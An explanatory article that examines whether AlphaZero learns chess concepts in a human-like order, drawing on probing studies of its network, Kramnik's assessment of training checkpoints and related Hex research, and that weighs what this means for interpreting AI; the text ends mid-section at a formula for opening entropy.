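# Do neural networks learn chess the way people do, and would that make AI easier to understand?

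## What would it mean for a network to learn chess as people do?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI company, presented in December 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without copying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Parts of its progress still looked like a human beginner's. The chess news site ChessBase reported that early in its training, AlphaZero judged positions largely by material, meaning the pieces each side has left, and only later gave more weight to subtler things such as king safety.

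Some writers on AI argue that if AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, ends up treating chess in roughly human terms, then perhaps machine cognition in general is less foreign than people fear, and researchers will be able to look inside an advanced AI system and understand what it is doing. Others call AlphaZero alien. To weigh these views, it helps to know what AlphaZero is, what people built into it, and what kind of similarity to human players is in question.

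### How AlphaZero learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, applies a simple rule (often replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. For a chess network, the input encodes a position and the output is a judgement about it.

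The network's parameters start as random numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. It computes a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and works out which small change to each parameter would lower it. It then makes all these changes and repeats the process with new examples. Nothing in the code refers to concepts like "king safety" or "fork". If the network comes to use such concepts, they are somewhere in its activations, without labels.

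AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy **p** and a value *v* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value estimates the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaZero does not play on these snap judgements alone. It combines the network with a tree search, which explores future positions. During training, the search ran 800 simulated lines of play before every move. Each line starts from the current position and favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that the search has not yet tried much. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the moves that led there.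 The program then converts the number of times it tried each move from the current position into a second set of move probabilities. These probabilities, which Silver and colleagues write as **π**, are usually a better guide to what to play than the policy's.

The search improves on the policy's first guess by looking ahead. Suppose the policy gives a high probability to a capture that loses the queen two moves later. The first few simulated lines run into the loss, so the average for that capture drops, the search explores other moves in its remaining lines, and the visit counts come to favour one of those moves. Training then moves the policy towards the counts, so the network's first guess next time is closer to what the search found, and a search that starts from better guesses finds better moves. The rules of chess keep this process from being circular by supplying information from outside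 the network. They determine the true result of every finished game, *z* (−1, 0 or +1), which the value output learns to predict.

The loss puts all of this in one line:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network's value was 0.2 and the game ended in a loss, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The middle term penalizes a policy that differs from the search. If the search gave 70% of its visits to one move and 30% to another, while the policy gave them 10% and 90%, the term is about 1.64. A policy that matched the search exactly would give 0.61, the lowest possible value for that position. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's parameters. The term grows with their size, and *c* sets its weight. It discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

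AlphaZero starts with random parameters, so its first moves are more or less random. Its chess training took nine hours and ran for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 examples. In that time, 5,000 specialised chips produced 44 million games. After four hours AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion among conventional chess programs. The finished version played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

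AlphaZero learned chess with far more practice than a person could ever get. It played 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour without sleep. MIT Technology Review's article *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reports an explanation that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder and a strong chess player, suggested at a conference: people also learn by reading about the game and watching others play. If AlphaZero's learning resembles a person's, the resemblance must be in something other than the amount of practice.

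### What the blank slate leaves in

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's method as *tabula rasa*, a blank slate, meaning that training starts from random weights and uses no human games or advice. Unlike AlphaZero, the version of Stockfish it played scored positions with features that people had written and tuned, including material, pawn structure and king safety, and used an opening book and tables of solved endgames.

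AlphaZero also differs from DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo began by studying thousands of games between human experts and only then improved by self-play, as The Economist explained in *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*. Human habits in such a network prove little, because it may have copied them from those games. Much of the discussion focuses on AlphaZero because it had no human games to copy.

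Still, AlphaZero starts with a good deal of knowledge built in. It has the complete rules of the game, and its search uses them to work out which position follows from each move, when a game is over and who has won. The network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. For each of the last eight positions, there is a separate grid for each type of piece on each side, and other grids record information such as castling rights and repetitions. The network therefore never has to discover that the board has rows and columns, or that bishops and rooks are different kinds of piece. Its output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.

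The network is also convolutional: it applies the same small pattern detectors at every square, so it can use what it learns about one part of the board in another. Silver and colleagues point out that this suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere, better than chess, where pawns only move forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. People also designed the search. DeepMind had tuned its settings for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero and was the first to learn without human games, using an automatic method called Bayesian optimisation. AlphaZero mostly reused those settings. Even the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves depends on how many legal moves a typical position in each game has.

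Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, pointed out right after Hassabis's talk that a great deal of human knowledge went into building AlphaZero. But none of the items above is what a coach would call a chess concept. Nobody told the network that a queen is worth more than a knight or that an exposed king is a liability, so if such ideas turn up inside it, it learned them in training. However, a human beginner also starts with the board, the pieces and the rules. Two learners may come to resemble each other because they face the same game, and this possibility applies to every later step of the argument.

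### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning from chess to intelligible AI runs like this:

1. A network that learns chess from a blank slate goes through stages that resemble a human learner's.
2. The best explanation of the resemblance is that the network and the person share concepts, or even a way of thinking.
3. What is true of chess networks in this respect is true of large neural networks in general.
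4. Therefore people will be able to understand advanced AI from the inside.

ChessBase supplied the first step of the argument when it called the shift from counting material to weighing other factors "surprisingly human-like". Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, treated the chess findings as relevant to the "natural abstractions" hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will converge on the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. If the hypothesis is right, the argument would extend from chess to everything else.

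Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, reached the same conclusion without relying on chess. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said that AI systems will probably become easier to understand as they become more powerful. He reasoned that a system with one narrow task can use odd features that happen to work for that task, while a system that handles a broad range of situations needs broadly useful features. People already use many of those, he argued, such as objects, causes, agents and deception. He imagined a researcher finding a neuron that responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. Shah called this largely an intuition. He agreed that AI systems would eventually go beyond the features people use, but thought they would learn the human ones first.

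*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov, Tomašev and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of AlphaZero's internals, and its team included Hassabis and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They wrote that if strong networks' representations bear no resemblance to human concepts, people's ability to understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions will be restricted. A faithful explanation describes the computation that actually produced the output, not just a plausible story about it. In the 2022 journal version, they asked whether a system that developed without human input must be "inevitably opaque". In a LessWrong thread on the paper, one of the team described the work as studying whether interpretability, the examination of what a network represents and computes, should be possible in principle.

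McGrath and colleagues say that understanding will be limited without shared concepts. The argument above needs the much stronger claim that shared concepts are enough for understanding. Two people can share a vocabulary, and one can still have no idea why the other did something. Similarly, a researcher who finds representations of material and king safety in a network's activations has yet to learn whether the network uses them and how it weighs one against the other.

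The third step has not been established either. In *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a brief and admittedly incomplete page, AI Impacts treats the general question as open.

### Four kinds of likeness

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "human-like", which can mean at least four things here.

A network is human-like in *order* if it picks up concepts and habits of play in the same sequence as people. It is human-like in *concepts* if its activations encode the quantities players reason with, no matter when in training they appeared. It is human-like in *moves* if it chooses the moves people choose and blunders in the same positions. It is human-like in *mechanism* if it arrives at a move by the same kind of computation as a person.

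One kind of similarity can occur without the others. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat evaluated positions using human concepts that people had programmed into it, but it examined about 70 million positions a second, far more than a person can. A program that looked up its moves in an archive of amateur games would play like an amateur without having an amateur's concepts or way of thinking. Two grandmasters who understand a position in the same terms may well choose different moves. And two learners might both learn about material first because it is easy to count and predicts who wins, but have little in common after that.

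AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's number, because its network steers the search towards promising lines. Silver and colleagues called this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". It is more human-like than Stockfish's approach, but the description is still generous, because a person examines at most a few positions a second.

The argument's first step, about stages of learning, requires only that networks and people learn chess in a similar order. The second step explains that similarity by shared concepts or, in its bolder form, a shared mechanism. It requires evidence that this explanation is better than the rival one, in which the game itself imposes the order. Extending the result to large networks in general requires that networks and people still share concepts when the subject is no longer a small board with fixed rules,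 but a domain where people themselves disagree about what the concepts are.

The conclusion requires more than shared concepts. To understand a decision, people must also know the mechanism the network used to combine those concepts, but that mechanism does not have to be human. Stockfish searches in a way that no person could imitate, yet its programmers can explain how it works. A system can therefore be "alien", meaning unlike human cognition in its concepts or mechanism, and still be possible to understand.

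Human-like moves matter only as indirect evidence of human-like concepts, and are not part of the argument itself. If a half-trained network made a beginner's mistakes, that would be some reason to suspect it had a beginner's concepts.

### Human-like or alien?

From the start, reports on AlphaZero and its relatives have described them as both like and unlike human learners, sometimes within a single paragraph. The Economist described AlphaGo Zero's training as at times "eerily human-like" and at others "decidedly alien". Both comparisons concern the order in which the program learned. About three hours in, it was capturing stones greedily, a phase that most human beginners also go through. Yet it was slow to master ladders, a simple repeating pattern of chase and escape that runs diagonally across the board and that human novices soon learn to read ahead.

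Hassabis gave the best-known statement of the alien view at the California conference, where he said that AlphaZero played chess neither like a human nor like a program: "It plays in a third, almost alien, way." MIT Technology Review reported his examples. In one, AlphaZero gave up a bishop and a queen for a positional advantage that eventually won. In another, it put its queen in the corner of the board, normally a poor place for the most mobile piece, to surprising effect. Go experts had used the same word some months earlier, after DeepMind released 55 games that a version of AlphaGo had played against itself. *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (Nextgov, 2017) reported that the games were repeatedly described as "Amazing. Strange. Alien." That version was older than AlphaGo Zero and belonged to a line of programs that had begun with human games, so strange moves are evidently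 not unique to programs that learn without them.

However, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them frequently during training. DeepMind wrote the following year, in *AlphaZero*, that the program had found common human motifs on its own and had also developed new strategies.

People have mostly called AlphaZero's moves alien, but the argument does not depend on them. Hassabis also speculated about the cause. He suggested that because AlphaZero teaches itself, it may benefit from not following the usual practice of assigning values to pieces and trying to minimise losses. That is a claim about concepts, and the later study he co-authored gives it at most partial support, since material became important to AlphaZero's evaluation before its importance declined. A queen sacrifice looks the same whether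 the program has no concept of material or has one but gives it little weight in that position, so telling the two apart requires looking at the activations.

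## Which human chess concepts can be found inside AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to search AlphaZero's activations for human chess concepts. A linear probe is a simple model that tries to predict a concept, such as king safety, from the activations of one layer. If it predicts well on positions it wasn't trained on, that layer holds information about king safety in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show whether AlphaZero uses the information to choose its moves.

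### How the probes work

A probe needs an exact value to predict, so McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Another returns the difference between the two sides' pawn counts. A more complicated one, mobility, scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's.

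The team took many such functions from Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by combining separate scores for features such as mobility and threats. They added 116 other concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, and the newest versions no longer contain such functions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, reports that Stockfish's developers switched to a neural network for evaluation and removed the last handwritten formulas in 2023.

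The team drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. AlphaZero had not trained on any of these games. Each probe for a numerical concept was trained on 100,000 positions, with another 30,000 used to choose its settings and 30,000 more for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left only 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

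AlphaZero's network has 20 layers (strictly, blocks of two layers each). Every one of them computes 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*g*(**z**) = **w**·**z** + *b*

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise, on average over the training positions,

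(*g*(**z**) − *c*)² + λ‖**w**‖₁

where *c* is the true value of the concept. The second term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and λ sets how much that sum counts. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to get by with a small number of activations. That is why the team describes its probes as sparse. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

The team trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of a series of checkpoints saved over a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores against layer and training step, and called the results "what-when-where" plots because they show what the network encodes, when in training it starts to encode it, and where in the network.

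The score for a numerical concept is *r*², which compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the concept's average value. A probe scores 0 if it does no better than that guess and 1 if it is always exactly right. At 0.75, its squared error is a quarter as large as the guess's, so its typical error is half as large. For example, if always guessing the average typically missed Stockfish's score by two pawns, the probe would typically miss by about one. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

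### What a rising score measures

Stockfish calculates king safety from the position. The network's input contains the whole position, so no layer can add missing information about king safety. However, a layer can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum recovers the concept, which previously would have taken a long calculation. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in *r*² to mean that the network has made the concept more accessible to an observer who can only use a linear model.

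This is also why the probes have to be simple. A probe that was itself a large neural network could learn to compute king safety from the raw board, and would then appear to find king safety at every layer of any network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which applies probes to a chess network that plays without search, starts from a similar principle. It argues that if the model understands a concept, some direction in its activation space should separate the positions that have the concept from those that do not.

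The team ran the same probes on the raw input to measure how much a weighted sum can recover without the network. They also ran them on the untrained network, because its random weights mix the input into 16,384 numbers, which can by itself make some concepts easier to recover. For many concepts both scores were low, so the later rise in scores must come from what AlphaZero learned.

As a last control, the team trained probes to predict random labels, and the score was zero everywhere. If each position gets its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new positions, so this result mainly confirms that the scoring works. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control for language models is more demanding. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how they gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared.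 A probe can learn such labels by memorising words, so its score on them indicates how much of its score on the real task might also come from memorising.

### What turned up, and where

Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores stay low at every layer until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rise quickly. Within a trained network, they also rise from layer to layer until they level off at around the tenth. Stockfish's total score follows this pattern, and from 64,000 steps onwards its *r*² is above 0.75 after ten layers.

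That figure is high, but it is also the least surprising one. Stockfish's total estimates who is winning, and AlphaZero is trained to predict who will win, so any two good evaluators would largely agree. More specific concepts are better evidence that AlphaZero and people have concepts in common. AlphaZero is not trained to identify whether the player to move is in check or whether a pawn is pinned to the king, but the team found information about such things as well.

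McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second AlphaZero, trained from different random weights, and got similar plots. Nobody outside DeepMind could check the original plots, because the company has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, therefore used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains chess networks by AlphaZero's method on games played by volunteers' computers. They probed 12 checkpoints from a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture for eight concepts, including check, doubled pawns and threats to either queen, and for a set of random labels. They reported "a striking similarity" to the DeepMind plots. The pattern evidently does not depend on DeepMind's own training run, but Leela's design is so similar to AlphaZero's that the result can hardly show whether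 a very different learner would develop the same concepts.

Some concepts did not fit the pattern. The probes did not recover some pawn concepts at any layer or checkpoint. The score for a mate threat, meaning the opponent could give checkmate in one move, kept rising throughout the network instead of levelling off halfway.

Stockfish's scores for material, threats and imbalance (a correction for how well particular combinations of pieces work together) are easiest to predict from AlphaZero's early layers and become harder to predict from later ones. Material also becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The threats score first becomes easier to predict and then harder as AlphaZero gets stronger.

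This fading is more interesting because each block adds its output to the numbers it received, so whatever one layer has worked out is passed to the next by default. If a concept becomes hard to recover, later blocks have probably cancelled it, obscured it with other information or merged it into something else. One natural explanation is that once the network has combined material with everything else that bears on the result, it may no longer need a separate record of who has more pieces.

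Some evidence supports a simpler explanation for imbalance, that the network's evaluation depends little on it. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a handful of Stockfish's concepts, and imbalance had a weight close to zero. They note that this agrees with its disappearance from the last layer.

So human concepts describe the first half of the network much better than the second. The team concludes that the later layers are either selecting moves or computing features missing from its list of concepts. The poorer fit in the later layers is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand how AlphaZero decides, because those layers are closest to the decision.

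### The positions with a queen to capture

An *r*² below 1 leaves some of the concept unexplained. McGrath and colleagues found a reason for this other than the obvious one, that AlphaZero's idea of the concept is a poor copy of ours. They took the best probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer ten of the fully trained network, and examined the worst 0.05% of its errors on the test positions. In 12 of these cases, the probe's prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

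Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White is about to take back. Stockfish's evaluation function adds up the pieces on the board at that moment, so it gives Black an enormous advantage. Any club player can see that White will win the queen back on the next move. The probe was trained only to match Stockfish's evaluation, but its prediction was closer to the club player's.

The team hypothesises that the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently. Stockfish's search follows a series of captures until the position is quiet, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for unfinished exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's value for that position, so the network has to account for the recapture itself, which takes a small amount of look-ahead. The probe had learned which activations go with a good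 score in ordinary positions, and in the middle of a queen trade those activations already reflected the coming recapture. The mate-threat result also suggests look-ahead, since recognising a mate threat means considering the opponent's next move.

Twelve positions is a small sample, and nobody tested the hypothesis by changing the search and retraining. But if it is right, the probe's predictions differ from Stockfish's values partly because Stockfish differs from human players. Stockfish's formulas are a convenient substitute for human concepts, and where they are crude, a network that understood the position in a more human way would get a lower *r*². The variance a probe leaves unexplained is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the network's understanding is from a human's.

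### Having information and using it

The most serious limit on these results is that the probes show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. For example, AlphaZero's tenth layer might contain a good measure of king safety that the rest of the network doesn't use.

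This possibility has proved real in other networks. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased a property from a network's activations by removing the directions from which a linear probe could recover it, then measured how the network's behaviour changed. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much the network's performance depended on it.

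*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many simpler features and compared the features a probe relied on with those that affected the model's output. The two sets overlapped, and switching off the shared features changed the model's answers much more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe used. So some of the features a probe uses may well drive the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights alone do not show which ones.

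McGrath and colleagues ran no such experiment on AlphaZero. They note that causal methods for studying concepts exist, but say they preferred not to assume a causal structure that might misrepresent the real mechanism. Their probes therefore support the claim that AlphaZero's activations contain information about many human concepts, but the argument from chess to intelligible AI depends on the stronger claim that AlphaZero thinks in terms of those concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, excludes probing on its own from its definition of mechanistic interpretability because it generally gives no actionable understanding of the mechanism.

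Hammersborg and Strümke tried another way to guarantee that the network uses the information they identify. They put a second network in front of the chess network and trained it to hide as much of the board as possible without spoiling the choice of move. The chess network cannot be using anything that is hidden. But the two networks have to train together, which required too much computation for a full-size chess network learning from scratch, so the researchers trained a new network to copy the original's move probabilities. The guarantee therefore applies only to the copy. The method also identifies which pieces matter without explaining how the network uses them.

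Even if the probing result is read only as a claim about what information AlphaZero contains, it is less specific than the names of the concepts suggest. In real games, the side with more mobility usually has more threats and the safer king, so a probe for threats might get much of its score by measuring mobility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar problem in language, where a probe for parts of speech succeeds by detecting how common a word is. The raw-input control catches the simplest version of this problem. A weighted sum can count pieces directly from the input, so any success that came from counting would also show up in the control. The control does not help when a probe confuses two concepts that both take real computation. Telling those apart would require positions chosen to have one concept without the other, such as quiet positions with high mobility and no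 threats, and random human games are not selected that way.

There is also no agreed score above which a network counts as representing a concept. An *r*² of 0.75 seems high enough, but 0.4 is harder to judge. The same plots can therefore support either the claim that AlphaZero has human concepts or the claim that it is alien, depending on the threshold chosen. The rise and fall of a single concept's score is more reliable evidence, since the comparison uses the same concept and the same test positions throughout.

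The scores also depend on the kind of probe. A more flexible one might have recovered the missing pawn concepts, or found material still encoded in the late layers in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A failed probe therefore shows only that the concept is not available in linear form. A successful one is stronger evidence that the network represents the concept, because a sparse weighted sum is too simple to compute most of it from scratch.

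### What nobody thought to look for

A high *r*² means that the activations account for most of the variation in a concept, not that the concept accounts for most of the variation in the activations. A layer could give perfect scores for every concept on the list even if most of its 16,384 numbers encoded something no chess player has ever thought of. The probing results therefore cannot quite support Mini's claim that AlphaZero "settles on relatively interpretable abstractions for chess".

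To get some idea of the rest, McGrath and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no list of concepts. It takes the activations from many positions and looks for a small set of recurring patterns, or factors, that can be added together in different amounts to approximately rebuild those activations. The team asked for 36 factors in each of the 20 blocks, 720 in total. For any position, each factor has a strength on every square, so a person can look at where it is strong across many boards and try to say what it responds to.

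Some factors had a recognisable meaning, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained, which fits the earlier finding that the probes work less well there. The unexplained factors may not be alien concepts. The factorisation finds patterns that rebuild the activations efficiently, and the network may not use those patterns as units. A factor could mix parts of two sensible ideas, or it could be an ordinary chess idea that nobody recognised from coloured squares. Still, the probes test for concepts that people already have, so they were bound to make AlphaZero look more familiar than this open-ended search did.

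The method's dependence on a list of concepts also limits where it can be used. In *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the Alignment Forum post that shared the paper, the writer was moderately encouraged about interpretability but worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write a concept as code. Chess is unusual in having decades of such code available. There may be other ways to get concepts, and McGrath and colleagues mention work on Go networks that derived them from people's written comments on games.

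### Presence and use in Hex

At about the same time, Lovering and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex and tested whether it used human concepts as well as whether it represented them. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells. Each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. The game has a well-developed theory. In a "bridge", for example, two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one, the player can take the other, so the stones are as good as connected. A "dead" cell is an empty cell that can no longer affect the result, whoever fills it.

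Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes for such concepts, with shuffled boards as a control, and then gave the program problems that required it to use the same concepts in play. The program won by using patterns that help a player connect, but it was less reliable at avoiding cells that are not worth playing in. In a quarter of the tests, it filled a cell that was dead or that one side had already effectively captured. The program therefore does not always act on whatever information about those cells a probe can find in its activations.

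The final layers best encoded concepts related to short-term planning near the end of the game, while the middle layers best encoded those related to long-term planning. In chess, too, the mate-threat score keeps rising to the end of the network, well after many other scores have levelled off.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the tree search discovers a concept before the network encodes it. One would expect this, since the network learns from the search. But it complicates the evidence from play, because early in training a program with search can save a bridge by trying the alternatives and finding that they lose, before a probe could detect the concept of a bridge in its network.

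The behavioural tests therefore show that the program plays as if it had the concept, and the probes show that the network contains the relevant information. Lovering and colleagues did not connect these findings by testing whether removing the information about a bridge from the activations would stop the program from defending that bridge.

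## Does AlphaZero learn in the order that people do?

The linear probes give only a rough idea of the order in which AlphaZero learns, because the scores for many concepts start to rise together around 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues got a clearer sequence from the network's value output, its estimate of who will win. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a few human concepts could predict that estimate and how much each contributed to the prediction.

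### Material first

The team fitted this model:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₆*c*₆ + *b*)

Each *c* is Stockfish's score for one of six concepts: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space (roughly, how much room a side has for its pieces). The tanh function squeezes the total to between −1 and 1, the same range as the network's value. The team chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to bring *v̂* as close as possible to AlphaZero's value over 100,000 positions. They had first divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions. If material had a weight of 0.6 and king safety 0.2, a typical difference in material would therefore change the total three times as much as a typical difference in king safety.

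In the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, material is the first concept to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, starting at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow from 32,000. Both points are very early in a run of a million steps, but at the rate of the original AlphaZero training run, 16,000 steps correspond to about a million games.

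The 2022 journal version, which averages over three training runs, gives earlier starting points. The weights for material and space are reliably different from zero at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility are reliably different from zero only after 8,000 steps, and they don't grow much until 32,000. A concept's starting point depends on how small a weight the measurement can detect, so the later growth is better evidence of the order. The preprint, by contrast, describes space as emerging late. Players usually think of space as one of the subtler ideas in chess, so if AlphaZero really learns it at the same time as material, it differs from human beginners in this respect.

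The team fitted a second model using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values come close to the conventional ones. Doggers's Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* lists those as nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn.

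Nobody gave AlphaZero these numbers, so it is impressive that it ended up agreeing with people on them. But it learned in a slightly different order from a human beginner, who usually gets the exact piece values in one of the first lessons and hears about king safety later. At 32,000 training steps, king safety was already helping to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, while the piece values were still settling.

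The regression also has to divide weight among concepts that tend to occur together in real games, which already made the probes hard to interpret. This weakness affects the later part of the sequence, where Doggers points out that material levels off and then loses importance as mobility and king safety gain it. The shift resembles a maturing player who stops counting pieces and starts to weigh other things. But material could lose weight either because the network relies on it less or because the other scores have become better predictors of the same judgement.

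### A world champion reads the games

Kramnik studied games between checkpoints from a single training run. The team paired the checkpoint at 16,000 steps with the one at 32,000, 32,000 with 64,000, and 64,000 with 128,000, and gave him 100 games from each pairing. He described the differences in play before he saw any of the other results, so the regression could not have influenced him.

McGrath and colleagues report his view that, in the first pairing, the 16,000-step version had a crude understanding of material. It misjudged exchanges in complicated positions and ended up with fewer pieces. The 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of material and won all 100 games.

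In the second pairing, the 64,000-step version won 79 games and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks, including sacrifices that brought an advantage only much later, and overestimated its own attacks. He added that the 64,000-step version seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

The two versions in the third pairing again differed in king safety. The 128,000-step version was much better at telling which attacks would work. When its opponent sacrificed a piece for an attack, it sometimes took the piece, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in endgames and in positional play, the slow improvement of one's position without immediate threats.

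Kramnik's account agrees well with the regression. He describes AlphaZero learning about material first, then king safety, then how to judge better when one is worth more than the other. His account is also independent evidence, since it comes from games rather than from the value output. But he was describing how two versions differed, not what each one knew. If both were equally bad at endgames, their games would give him little reason to mention endgames. He also had only the vocabulary of human chess to describe what he saw. He told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find some patterns meaningful that make little sense to people, and an account in terms of material and king safety would leave those out.

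### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also said that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics, which are short sequences of moves that win material or force checkmate, before positional skills. Doggers says that this, too, feels similar to how people learn chess.

McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation based on the tree search. Early in training, the policy gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search is spread across many moves and cannot look far ahead. If each side has 30 legal moves, a move and a reply can be combined in 900 ways, more than the 800 lines that the search explores. As the policy learns to give bad moves low probabilities, the search can look further ahead along the remaining ones, which lets it find short tactics first and long-term plans later.

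To test his remark, Kramnik chose ten openings that lead to sharp, tactical play and ten that lead to quiet, positional play. All were supposed to give both sides equal chances. The team then had successive checkpoints play 100 games from each opening, or 1,000 per set.

| Checkpoints | Openings | Later version won | Drew | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
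| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The Elo gain is 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. In the first row, *s* is 0.823 + 0.068, or 0.891, which gives 365 points.

The later version gained slightly more in the tactical openings both times, by 22 points and then by 29. If all the games were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 18 and 12 points, so the first could easily be due to chance and the second would be less likely to be. But the games are not independent, because each set comes from only ten openings, and a couple of unusual openings could shift the result.

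The Elo gain may also be smaller in positional openings because they produce more draws. A draw pulls the score towards a half, which reduces the Elo gain whatever the players have learned. Excluding draws, the later version won a larger share of games in positional openings than in the others, with 98% against 95% in the first comparison and 91% against 81% in the second.

Even a large difference would not clearly show which skill AlphaZero learned first. If it learned tactics first and positional play afterwards, the positional openings should show the larger gain in the later comparison. They do not, although much of the positional learning may come after 128,000 steps, beyond the range of the test. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence that tactical skill might develop "before or faster than" positional skill, but the experiment cannot distinguish learning earlier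 from learning faster. Kramnik's impression may be right, but this test adds very little evidence for it.

### Five centuries of first moves

AlphaZero's openings change abruptly soon after it begins to understand material. For about the first 25,000 steps, its policy gives White's 20 possible first moves almost equal probability. Then, within about 10,000 steps, it adopts 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn forward two squares and is one of the most popular first moves in human chess. Black's four most familiar replies to 1. e4 start with 20% of the probability, an even share for four of 20 possible moves, and have 80% by step 60,000. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network must first know enough about piece values and mobility for a good opening to make a noticeable difference. They add that the timing depends on their training settings, such as how often self-play switches to the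 newest network.

The team compared this development with the history of human chess, using games from ChessBase's archive. They measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

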